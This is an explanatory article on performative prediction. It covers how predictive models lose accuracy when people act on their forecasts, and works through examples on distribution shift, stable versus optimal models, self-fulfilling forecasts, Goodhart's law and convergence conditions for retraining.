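# Why predictive AI models can fail when they change their own environment, and what the failure can warn of

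## What a predictive model learns and how it loses accuracy

A predictive model is a computer program that uses patterns in past cases to estimate something unknown, such as next week's sales or a patient's risk of cancer. People usually want the estimate so they can act on it, and their actions can change the outcome the model estimated. The model's own influence may then make it less accurate, or make it appear so.

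A shop's stock forecast is one of the simplest cases. Suppose a shop has 120 bags of rice, sells 20 a day and expects its next delivery in eight days. The model predicts that the rice will run out after six days. The manager sees this and orders 60 more bags, which arrive in time, so the shop doesn't run out. The shop later logs the result as "shortage predicted, no shortage" and counts it as an error, but the forecast was right about what would have happened if the manager had done nothing. A bad forecast would have left the same entry, for example if the model had overestimated demand and the rice would have lasted without the extra order.

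The shop is invented, but such models exist. *A Machine Learning Approach to Inventory Stockout Prediction* describes one built on data from a retailer with over 1.6 million separate stock items. *Stock-out Prediction in Multi-echelon Networks* (2017) explains that companies would want such a model because running out of stock is expensive and a warning gives them time to prevent it. A forecast of this kind is most useful when a company acts on it and prevents the stockout, which makes the forecast false.

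### What the model takes from past data

To train a model, a developer supplies past cases, each with its inputs (stock level, recent sales, day of the week) and its known outcome (whether the item ran out). The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the average difference between its estimates and the recorded outcomes as small as possible. The model learns an association between inputs and outcomes, in this case how often items with similar inputs ran out in the past. In symbols, it approximates P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome Y given the inputs X. Training doesn't capture why low stock led to shortages, or that it did so only when nobody placed an extra order.

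That summary carries over to new cases only if the same process produces them. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the standard theory of machine learning assumes something stronger, that no model's predictions can alter the process. This assumption is harmless for predicting tomorrow's rain, which a forecast can't change, but it fails for the shop as soon as the manager acts on the forecast.

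The usual remedy for an ageing model is to retrain it on newer data. This works well when conditions have changed and the new data reflect the change. In the shop, though, the new data include weeks when stock was low and demand was high but no shortage followed, because the manager had ordered more. Unless the extra orders are among the inputs, the retrained model will treat low stock as fairly safe. It will then give fewer warnings, the manager will place fewer extra orders, and the shortages will come back. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the same danger in hospitals, where a model retrained on patients whom staff successfully helped can underestimate the risk for patients who get no help.

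Retraining can also go wrong when the shortage does happen. If customers want 100 bags and the shop has 80, the till records 80 sales, and a model fitted to sales will underestimate demand. The shop then stocks less and sells out sooner. Inventory researchers call this the spiral-down effect. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) gives an example in which stock levels deteriorate steadily after a stock-out, though it notes that any real inventory manager would overrule forecasts that bad.

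### Ways to measure accuracy

"Accuracy" covers several measures that can change independently, so whether a model has failed may depend on which one somebody checks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calculates many of them for 894 women with an ovarian tumour, of whom 434 had a malignant one. A model called ADNEX estimated each woman's probability of malignancy before surgery. At a commonly recommended cut-off of 10%, the model put 578 women in the high-risk group, and 414 of them had a malignant tumour. The other 316 women were below the cut-off, and 20 of them had a malignant tumour.

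| Measure | Meaning | ADNEX in these patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of cases with the outcome that the model flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of cases without the outcome that the model leaves unflagged | 296 of 460, or 64% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that have the outcome | 414 of 578, or 72% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random case with the outcome scores above a random case without it | 0.91 (a coin toss gives 0.5) |
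| Calibration | Agreement between estimated probabilities and actual frequencies | 23% more malignant tumours than the estimates add up to |

If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them have the disease. ADNEX ranked these women well by risk, but its predicted probabilities were too low.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on ranking. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave it unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% cut-off. A different weakness of positive predictive value is that it depends on how common the outcome is. If 10% of the tumours were malignant instead of 49%, with the sensitivity and specificity in the table unchanged, the positive predictive value would drop from 72% to about 23%. Similarly, restocking in the shop makes shortages rarer among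 the products the model flags, so a smaller share of warnings come true even if the model is as good as ever at identifying products at risk of running out.

### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, set out the usual classification. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome holds, as when a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the relation changes, for instance because doctors have revised a treatment and similar patients now fare differently. Real cases often combine types of shift, and Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare most do. The related term "concept drift" is looser, and many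 writers use it for any change over time in the process that generates the data.

A study from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia shows how much a shift harms a model and how much retraining helps. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used 409,307 emergency visits between July 2018 and June 2024 to build a model that predicts whether a child will need to be admitted, based on what the triage nurse records. They then ran the model through five years of the historical records as if it were in use, retraining it at intervals from a week to three years, or not at all.

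Without retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, a drop many people would accept. Over the same period, the error in the predicted number of beds needed each day, a test of calibration, rose from 2.73 to 10.6, at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day. Someone watching only the AUROC would have missed most of the loss in accuracy. Weekly retraining kept the AUROC at 0.838 and reduced the bed error in 2024 to about 1.8, and monthly retraining did almost as well over the five years. The model ran only on old records, so hospital staff could not act on its predictions. It therefore could not have caused the changes in the data, the largest of which began in January 2022, as COVID-19 started to spread widely in Western Australia.

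*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that a fraud detection model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell by 24% over four successive periods without retraining. Retrained versions scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the original, but each also declined as it aged. Part of the fall may come from the measure, since F1 is sensitive to how common fraud is, and the steepest drop coincided with a fall in the fraud rate from 3.49% to 3.13%.

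This kind of decline is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found it in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs, and adds that this figure does not estimate how many tools in a given field will degrade.

Knowing the form of a shift isn't enough to identify its cause. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that works at one hospital and fails at another. The inputs differ between the two sites, so the investigators try the standard statistical correction, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients. This barely helps because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient, so the measurements themselves need correcting.

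### Outside shift and self-caused shift

For a model that people act on, the most important cause of shift is the model itself. An outside shift, such as the pandemic in Perth, would have happened without the model, while a self-caused shift comes from the model's predictions and the actions people take on them. Both kinds can change either the inputs or the relation between inputs and outcome. An ageing population, for example, changes a hospital's inputs from outside. Fybish and Susnjak give two self-caused examples. A triage model changes the inputs by altering which patients arrive and when. A readmission model changes the relation between inputs and outcome, because its warnings prompt follow-up care that keeps patients at home. The restocked rice is also a change in this relation, because low stock used to lead to an empty shelf and now leads to a delivery.

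Most real systems have both kinds of shift at once. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write this down as a weighted mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and Dₜ(θ) for the data that appear at time t when that model is in use. D(θ) is the part that depends on the model, and Pₜ is the part that changes independently of it. The weight αₜ ranges from 0, where all the data depend on the model, to 1, where none do.

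The two parts are hard to tell apart because a change in either can lower the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that come true, by the same amount. Suppose staff restock 20% of the products that the shop's model flags, and none of those run out. Nobody acts on the other 80%, so α is 0.8, and half of those run out. The positive predictive value is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If demand weakens so that only a quarter of the untouched products run out, it falls to 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. If demand stays the same but staff come to trust the forecast and restock 60% of flagged products, α falls to 0.4 and the positive predictive value is 0.4 × 0.5, again 20%. The shop should retrain the model if demand has weakened, but if staff are acting on more warnings, retraining on the raw log would weaken warnings that work.

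Lee and Zrnic prove that a larger outside share in the mixture dilutes the feedback, so repeated retraining can work under stronger reactions to the model than it otherwise could. But the outside part may itself keep changing. They simulated loan applicants who adjust their finances to get a better credit score, using data on 30,000 people. A larger outside share helped retraining when the outside part stayed fixed, but hurt when it jumped at random from round to round. Their analysis adds the two parts together, so it leaves out cases where they interact, such as a shop whose staff follow the forecast more closely in a crisis.

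This subject has several names. The most common in machine learning is "performative prediction", after *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper by Perdomo and colleagues that founded the field. It argues that models' own influence is a common source of concept drift, and gives the example of fraud detection, where fraudsters adapt to the detector. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024), which studies continuous streams of data, contrasts "performative drift" with "intrinsic drift". Other papers use the terms endogenous and exogenous shift, feedback loops, or self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. "Strategic classification" refers to the narrower case where people change their own inputs to get a better result.

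This loss of accuracy also overlaps with Goodhart's law, the economists' maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but it can happen without anyone trying to manipulate the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest way home from a concert. So many drivers take that route that it jams.

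### What "critical inflection point" means

People discussing this kind of failure sometimes refer to a "critical inflection point" at which a model's influence becomes too great for it to predict accurately. The phrase loosely means a threshold, a level of some condition past which the system behaves in a qualitatively different way. In mathematics, an inflection point is a point where a curve changes the direction it bends, which need not involve a dramatic change.

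Suppose a forecasting model spreads through a chain of shops along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The spread begins to slow at the curve's inflection point, perhaps when half the shops have the model. If enough shops order extra stock in response to the same warning, they empty the supplier's warehouse and cause the shortage they were trying to avoid. The share of shops needed to do this is the threshold that matters to the forecast. It could be 20% or 80%, and if the warehouse is large enough, the shops never reach it.

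A sudden fall in accuracy does not prove that a model has crossed such a threshold. Gower-Winter and colleagues use "abrupt drift" for any sudden change in the process that generates the data, whatever the cause. A new virus, for example, can cause abrupt drift even when no model has influenced that process.

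## Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts, usually because people act on it. Kehrenberg and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of the field, trace the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that carries out an action instead of describing one. Someone who says "I promise," for example, has made a promise. The comparison is a little loose, since a forecast of a rice shortage can affect the shortage only if somebody acts on the forecast.

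### The formal definition

In the standard theory, a developer has one fixed source of data, D, and looks for the model that fits it best. Perdomo and colleagues replaced D with D(θ), the data that appear when people use the model with parameters θ. The distribution map is the rule that links each model to its data. In the shop, a cautious model gives many warnings, so its data contain many extra orders and few empty shelves. A less cautious model would lead to fewer orders and more empty shelves.

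A model's predictions can change the inputs, the outcomes or both. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that estimate each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low estimates. The help can change whether a student graduates, but not the past grades used in the estimate. When predictions change only the outcome, the effect is called "outcome performativity".

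To compare models, the theory needs a score. A loss function ℓ measures the error on a single case, for example as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters θ appear twice, once for the model that makes the predictions and once for the data it meets. Replacing the model therefore changes both. As a result, "the best model" can mean two different things:

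- A stable model has the lowest average loss of all models on the data that the stable model itself produces. Retraining it on those data returns the same model.
- An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which means that each candidate model counts with the data that it would produce itself.

A developer can check for stability by retraining the model on the data they already have and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is much harder to check, because data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform once people used it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because nothing in the data contradicts it even though a better model may exist.

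### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX, and the actual chance is

½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the coin's bias when the forecast has no influence, and ε is the feedback strength, which is how far the chance of heads moves when the prediction moves by one unit. Suppose both are 0.2. The cases X = +1 and X = −1 mirror each other, so we only need to follow X = +1.

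The ordinary solution is to train the model on coin tosses made before anyone uses it. The chance of heads in those tosses is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70, so the model learns θ = μ = 0.20 and predicts 0.70. Once the model is in use, the chance of heads rises to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.74, so the prediction is too low.

At the stable solution, the prediction equals the chance that it brings about, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ / (1 − ε) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The model then predicts a 0.75 chance of heads, which matches the actual chance. In this example, retraining alone moves θ towards 0.25, from 0.20 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and so on.

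**The optimal solution.** This one requires the performative risk. If the chance of heads is p and the prediction is f, the average squared loss is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first term is randomness that no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for predicting the wrong probability. Substituting p = ½ + μ + εθ and f = ½ + θ, and then simplifying, gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

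The slope of this curve is −0.4 + 1.2θ, which is zero at θ = 0.33. In general the optimum is μ / (1 − 2ε).

| Model | θ | Predicted chance | Actual chance in use | Randomness | Penalty | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.183 |

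The optimal model has the lowest risk even though its probabilities are the furthest from the truth. It overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points, which makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Part of its advantage comes from changing the coin's odds, an effect that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

The optimal model isn't stable, and retraining it would make things worse. While it is in use, the coin lands heads on 76.7% of tosses, so the retrained model has θ = 0.267. On the existing data, retraining lowers the average loss from 0.183 to 0.179. But the new model influences the coin less, which makes the coin harder to predict, and the loss in use rises to 0.186.

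These differences are small, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions on the loss and the distribution map. Without such conditions, the gap can be large. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that in the worst cases a stable model has the highest performative risk. This happens, for example, if the coin is fair without a forecast (μ = 0) and the feedback strength is 0.6. A model that always predicts 50% is stable, because the coin then lands heads half the time, and its risk is 0.25. A model that predicts heads with certainty when X = +1, and tails with certainty when X = −1, is right on 80% of tosses and has a risk of 0.20. Every model between these two also does better than the stable one, but the stable model's data show only a fair coin, so nobody would learn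 this from them.

In practice, unlike in the coin example, the distribution map is almost never known exactly. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no dataset that records a real one. Recording one would require putting many different models into use and logging what followed. Experiments in this area of research instead simulate people's reactions, often starting from real records. These simulations are weak evidence about how strongly real people react, but the definitions and proofs don't depend on them.

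### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

Performative predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, depending on the sign of the feedback strength. With positive feedback, a higher prediction leads to a higher outcome, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. With negative feedback, a higher prediction leads to a lower outcome, so the prediction is self-defeating. The rice forecast is an example, as is a school's forecast that a student will drop out, if it leads to extra help that keeps the student in school.

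Whether the feedback is positive or negative depends on what people do with the prediction. If the shop's manager reacts to a shortage warning by ordering more rice, the feedback is negative. If the manager instead posts a notice that rice may run out, customers may rush to buy it, making the same warning self-fulfilling.

Positive feedback can make a numerical forecast less accurate. In the coin example, the ordinary model was right that the chance of heads was 70% until people used it, and then positive feedback raised the chance to 74%. If the feedback strength is −0.2 instead, the chance falls to 66%, so the forecast is off by four points either way. The two signs differ more in their effects on yes-or-no forecasts, where self-fulfilling feedback can make a bad forecast look good and self-defeating feedback can make a good one look bad.

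### Older ideas about the same problem

The distribution map describes how the data change but not why. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner see this as an advantage, since one theory can then cover traffic, loans and schools. But the theory can't explain any particular reaction. Several older ideas explain some reactions, though each applies more narrowly.

The best-known example is the self-fulfilling prophecy. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton defined it as a false belief about a situation "evoking a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". In his example, set in 1932, depositors hear a rumour that a healthy bank is insolvent, and their withdrawals ruin it. In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy".

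Merton's idea explains why an error can persist even after events have tested it, since the depositors can point to the bank's collapse as proof that they were right. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this misunderstanding part of the definition by requiring that at least some of the people involved think their belief merely reflected reality. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, but Biggs doesn't count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since they all know how the convention works. Performative prediction requires neither a false belief nor a misunderstanding, so the shop's manager can know exactly why the shelf stayed full.

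The Lucas critique concerns the models that governments use to compare economic policies. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these models summarise how people behaved under past policies. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates of its effect assumed that firms would regard the credit as permanent, but firms that know it is temporary have a reason to buy sooner, while they can still claim it. Lucas calculated that a credit available for about one year in every six could raise investment by roughly 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, though he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce that figure somewhat.

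The Lucas critique adds the role of expectations and a warning about track records. Lucas accepted that the large economic models of his day forecast well over short periods, helped by frequent re-estimation, which is much the same as retraining. He argued that this success was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Here the policy changes people's behaviour, so a model can fail in this way even if its own forecasts never influenced anyone. If the government chooses the policy because of the model's forecasts, the failure becomes a case of performative prediction.

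Goodhart's law also comes from economic policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the original version, which is more specific than the popular maxim about measures and targets. It holds that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it to control events. Charles Goodhart was thinking of the link between the amount of money in the British economy and the country's output and prices. According to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), he and a colleague found in 1970 that this link looked quite stable, but it did not hold when policymakers tried to rely on it.

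Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law is about patterns that are genuine but depend on the institutions of the time. Its particular contribution is the idea that a real correlation may be useful for forecasting an outcome but useless for controlling it. Unlike the Lucas critique, the law does not explain how people decide what to do.

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, some of which he probably hadn't committed. These confessions improved the departments'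 figures but made them less reliable, and they led courts to give some burglars lighter sentences for admitting to more crimes.

Strategic classification, in which people adapt their inputs to the model, is the most precise of these ideas. The model is a classifier, meaning that it sorts cases into groups such as "approve" and "reject". Hardt and three co-authors coined the term in 2016. In the formula that Kehrenberg and colleagues give, a person whose true features are x₀ presents the features x that maximise

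u(x, θ) − c(x, x₀)

where u is the benefit of the model's decision and c is the cost of changing the features. Suppose a bank approves loans for applicants with a score of at least 600, approval is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising a score by d points costs (d/50)². It is then worth paying for a rise of up to 50 points. Everyone between 550 and 600 moves up to exactly 600, and nobody below 550 bothers. In the standard version of the theory their chance of repaying stays the same, so the bank approves more people who will default.

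Strategic classification is the only one of these ideas that predicts who will react and by how much. It requires an assumption about costs, and it leaves out anyone who isn't trying to influence the model, such as drivers who just follow their navigation system. Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction, in which costs and benefits determine the distribution map.

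### Which predictions count

Biggs suggests testing for a self-fulfilling prophecy by asking whether a different prediction would have led to a different outcome. The same test works for performative prediction in general.

A rain forecast is not performative, because it leads people to take umbrellas but doesn't affect whether it rains. A forecast of the return of Halley's comet isn't either, since, as Merton noted, the comet's orbit doesn't depend on astronomers' predictions. But if a model predicts how many people will get soaked, or how much damage a flood will do, its warnings can change the outcome. Whether a forecast is performative therefore depends on which outcome it predicts as well as on its audience.

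Sociologists often use "performativity" more broadly. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's three grades of performativity. It is "generic" if people use a model, "effective" if the model changes their behaviour, and "Barnesian" if the model makes the world more like the model. The umbrellas might count as effective performativity. The machine learning definition is narrower because it requires an effect on the data that the model learns from or predicts.

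A published election poll is a harder case because it is both a measurement and a forecast. Publishing it can't change how accurately it measured people's voting intentions that day, but it can affect the result it forecasts. Some voters may join the leading candidate's supporters (a bandwagon effect), and others may rally to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of influence made economic forecasting impossible, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can in principle still come true, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast continuously, without sudden jumps.

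Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point by which a forecast exceeds 50% wins her another 0.2 points. The feedback strength, k, is 0.2. If a pollster publishes 52%, she gets 52.4%. If the pollster publishes 52.5%, she gets 52 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 52.5%, and the forecast is correct. With an underdog effect of the same size, k is −0.2 and the correct forecast is about 51.7%. So Morgenstern was wrong that publication necessarily makes a forecast wrong, but a pollster would need to know k to find the correct forecast, and k is hard to measure.

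If the response does jump, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. So any forecast above 50% leads to few cases, and any forecast of 50% or less leads to many. The paper's solution is to make two forecasts, "many cases without distancing" and "few cases with distancing", which are both correct whatever the policymakers decide. The shop could do the same by predicting that the rice will run out in six days unless someone orders more. This works only if the forecaster has identified every important action through which the forecast affects the outcome.

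A secret forecast that nobody acts on isn't performative. Grunberg and Modigliani called such forecasts "private". In the coin example, ε is then 0, and the ordinary, stable and optimal models are all the same. The admission model at the Perth children's hospital wasn't performative either, because it ran only on old records. But secrecy alone isn't enough, because an investment fund that keeps its price forecasts secret can still move the price by trading on them.

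### When past models still matter

Perdomo and colleagues' definition mainly assumes that a model leads to the same distribution of data whenever it is put into use. This excludes outside shifts such as a pandemic, which Lee and Zrnic's mixture formula adds back. It also excludes the effects of remembering earlier predictions. For example, shop staff who have had three false alarms in a month may ignore the fourth warning, even though the model hasn't changed.

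The definition also doesn't specify how long the data take to settle. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may adjust to a navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may need years to learn what a new credit model rewards.

"Stateful" versions of the theory add the missing history. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map, Tr, which takes account of the previous data as well as the current model:

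dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Here dₜ stands for the data in round t. In one version, a fixed share δ of the data responds in each round and the rest stays as it was:

dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ)

Suppose a bank's new model will eventually raise the default rate from 10% to 20%, and δ is one half. The rate is 15% after one round, 17.5% after two and 18.75% after three. If the bank checks only after the first round, it will see half of the eventual change. When δ is 1, the full change happens in the first round, as in the original theory. Brown and colleagues also consider a case where some groups react to the current model while others still react to older ones because news reaches them late.

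When the environment has memory, stability requires a stable pair, a model and a set of data that leave each other unchanged, rather than a stable model alone. Brown and colleagues show that memory can prevent retraining from settling in cases where it otherwise would.

Farina and Perdomo drop the restrictions on memory and let the data depend on every past model in any way, as a listener's taste in music may depend on years of recommendations. There may then be no single stable model, so they require only that, over a long run, no fixed model has a noticeably lower average loss than the sequence of models that people actually used. They prove that several common ways of updating a model achieve this. However, the comparison uses only the data that the actual sequence produced. As with the coin, a different model might have led to data that were easier to predict.

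*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects to searching for an equilibrium at all. It argues that a model's influence is a permanent condition of applied machine learning that institutions have to keep managing, not a technical problem to solve. The objection is strongest where people's reactions keep changing, as they probably do in the music example, because there may be no equilibrium to find. It is weaker in cases like the coin, where the reaction is fixed and a developer can use the equilibrium to predict exactly where retraining will end up.

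## Why accuracy can fall suddenly

In the coin example, retraining moved the model towards a forecast that matched the outcome it caused. This worked because the forecast had only a weak effect on the coin. If people respond more strongly to a forecast, each retraining can overcorrect for the one before, and past a certain strength of response the errors grow instead of shrinking. Accuracy can also collapse because the system has two possible balance points and jumps from one to the other, or because people start gaming a rule once they benefit from doing so.

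### A crowd forecast

Suppose a public swimming pool publishes a forecast, p, of how many people will come on Saturday. People dislike crowds, so a higher forecast keeps more of them at home, and the attendance is

y = 900 − kp

If the forecast were zero, 900 people would come. For each extra visitor in the forecast, k people stay away, so the feedback is negative and k is its size. The pool retrains its model in the simplest way, by using last week's attendance as this week's forecast.

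The forecast is correct only if p = 900 − kp, which gives a balance point of 900 / (1 + k). With k = 0.5, this is 600. If 700 people came last Saturday, the pool forecasts 700, and 550 people come. The next five forecasts are 550, 625, 588, 606 and 597. The distance from 600 halves every week, and the forecasts soon become almost exact.

With k = 1.1, the balance point is about 429. If the pool forecasts 440, only 11 above the balance point, 416 people come. Each week's attendance becomes the next forecast, so the following forecasts are 416, 442, 413, 445 and 410. They alternate between below and above the balance point, and their distance from it grows by 10% a week. In general, a forecast d above the balance point leads to an attendance kd below it, so errors shrink if k is less than 1 and grow if k is more than 1.

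The value of k depends on how many people follow the forecast. Suppose all followers stay home if the forecast is 720 or more, half if it is 360, and so on in proportion. Then k is 1.25 times the share of visitors who follow the forecast.

| Share who follow the forecast | k | Balance point | Distance from balance ten weeks after a miss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 600 | 0.01 |
| 72% | 0.9 | 474 | 3.5 |
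| 80% | 1.0 | 450 | 10 |
| 88% | 1.1 | 429 | 26 |
| 96% | 1.2 | 409 | 62 |

People have good reason to start following an accurate forecast. If enough of them do, k passes 1 and the forecast stops being accurate, even though neither the pool's method nor the way each follower behaves has changed.

The errors can't grow forever, because some people ignore the forecast. When 88% follow it, the other 12%, or 108 people, come every week. After about 34 weeks, the pool forecasts 781 visitors and gets 108 one week, then forecasts 108 and gets 781 the next, and this alternation continues indefinitely. The long-run error jumps from zero just below k = 1 to about 540 people just above it, but the errors can grow slowly from week to week. Even at k = 1.2, the forecasts take about 20 weeks to reach their limits from the same small miss.

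Chance events, such as the weather, make the fall in accuracy less abrupt. If they typically move attendance by 30 people, the typical forecast error is 30 × √(2 / (1 − k)), which is 60 people at k = 0.5 and 134 at k = 0.9. Accuracy falls as k approaches the threshold because the system takes longer to recover from each disturbance, an effect called critical slowing down.

A model that the pool never retrains fails gradually instead. Suppose the pool trained it before anyone read the forecasts, so it always predicts 900. All the followers then stay at home, and the error equals their number, which is 360 people at k = 0.5, 720 at k = 1 and 792 at k = 1.1. The error is proportional to k, so it doesn't jump at k = 1. Retraining gives better forecasts at every value of k in the table, but it makes accuracy fall suddenly at one point.

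### The general condition

The best-known theorem on retraining extends this threshold to models with many parameters. It needs a general measure of feedback strength. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖₂

The right-hand side contains the ordinary distance between the two models' parameters. On the left, W₁ is the "earth mover's distance" between the data the two models produce. If each set of data were a pile of sand, W₁ would be the smallest average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. So ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The pool's model has a single parameter, the forecast, and raising it by one changes attendance by k, so ε = k.

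Two more quantities describe the loss function. Training looks for the parameters at which the loss stops falling, where its slope is zero.

- β (smoothness) limits how quickly the slope can change, and in particular how much it changes when a data point moves by one unit.
- γ (strong convexity) is the least curvature the loss can have. With a larger γ, the loss is a steeper-sided bowl, and a given tilt moves its lowest point less.

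Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. This is because a one-unit change in the model moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. The lowest point of the loss then moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is less than one, each correction is smaller than the one before.

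For the pool, we can take the loss to be ½(y − p)², whose slope is p − y. The slope changes by one when either the attendance or the forecast changes by one, so β and γ are both 1, and the condition becomes k < 1. The theorem depends only on the size of the feedback, so it also covers self-fulfilling forecasts. When their feedback strength is above 1, the forecasts move further and further in one direction instead of alternating.

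Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's assumptions is missing. In one example, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ, which has no curvature. Training then picks −1 whenever y is positive and 1 whenever y is negative, so the model swings between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the feedback ε is.

A system can also break the condition and still settle, because ε, β and γ describe the worst case over all models and data, which retraining may never come near.

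The same paper's credit-scoring simulation gives some evidence of this. It starts with the records of 18,357 people in a public dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, predicts default from ten features. After each new model, the simulated applicants change three features to look less risky: how much of their available credit they use, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Each of these features changes by ε times the model's weight on it, so a larger ε means the features are easier to change. The changes don't affect who defaults.

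In this set-up γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met this condition. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. A method that takes only one small step towards a better model in each round also settled for small values of ε, although none of those values met the theorem's condition for that method. In a version with only two features, retraining under strong feedback kept swinging back and forth.

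The largest effects in the simulation may depend on unrealistically strong reactions. One run used ε = 80. The features have a standard deviation of one, so a model weight of 0.1 would move a feature by eight standard deviations. As in other simulations in this field, the reaction is invented, so a real lender can't use the simulation to tell whether its own ε is closer to 0.01 or 80.

### How the retraining method moves the threshold

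The threshold at k = 1 depends on how the pool retrains its model as well as on how visitors respond to the forecasts. If the pool instead forecast the average of last week's forecast and last week's attendance, then after forecasting 440 and getting 416 visitors, it would forecast 428, almost exactly the balance point. Each week would multiply the forecast's distance from balance by (1 − k)/2, so the forecasts would settle for any k below 3. If the pool averaged its entire attendance history, each new week would count for less and less, and the forecasts would eventually settle at any value of k, provided attendance followed the formula.

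*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) gives more general support for using older data. It proves that the convergence rate of plain retraining can't be improved under the usual assumptions, then obtains better guarantees with a method that also uses data from earlier versions of the model.

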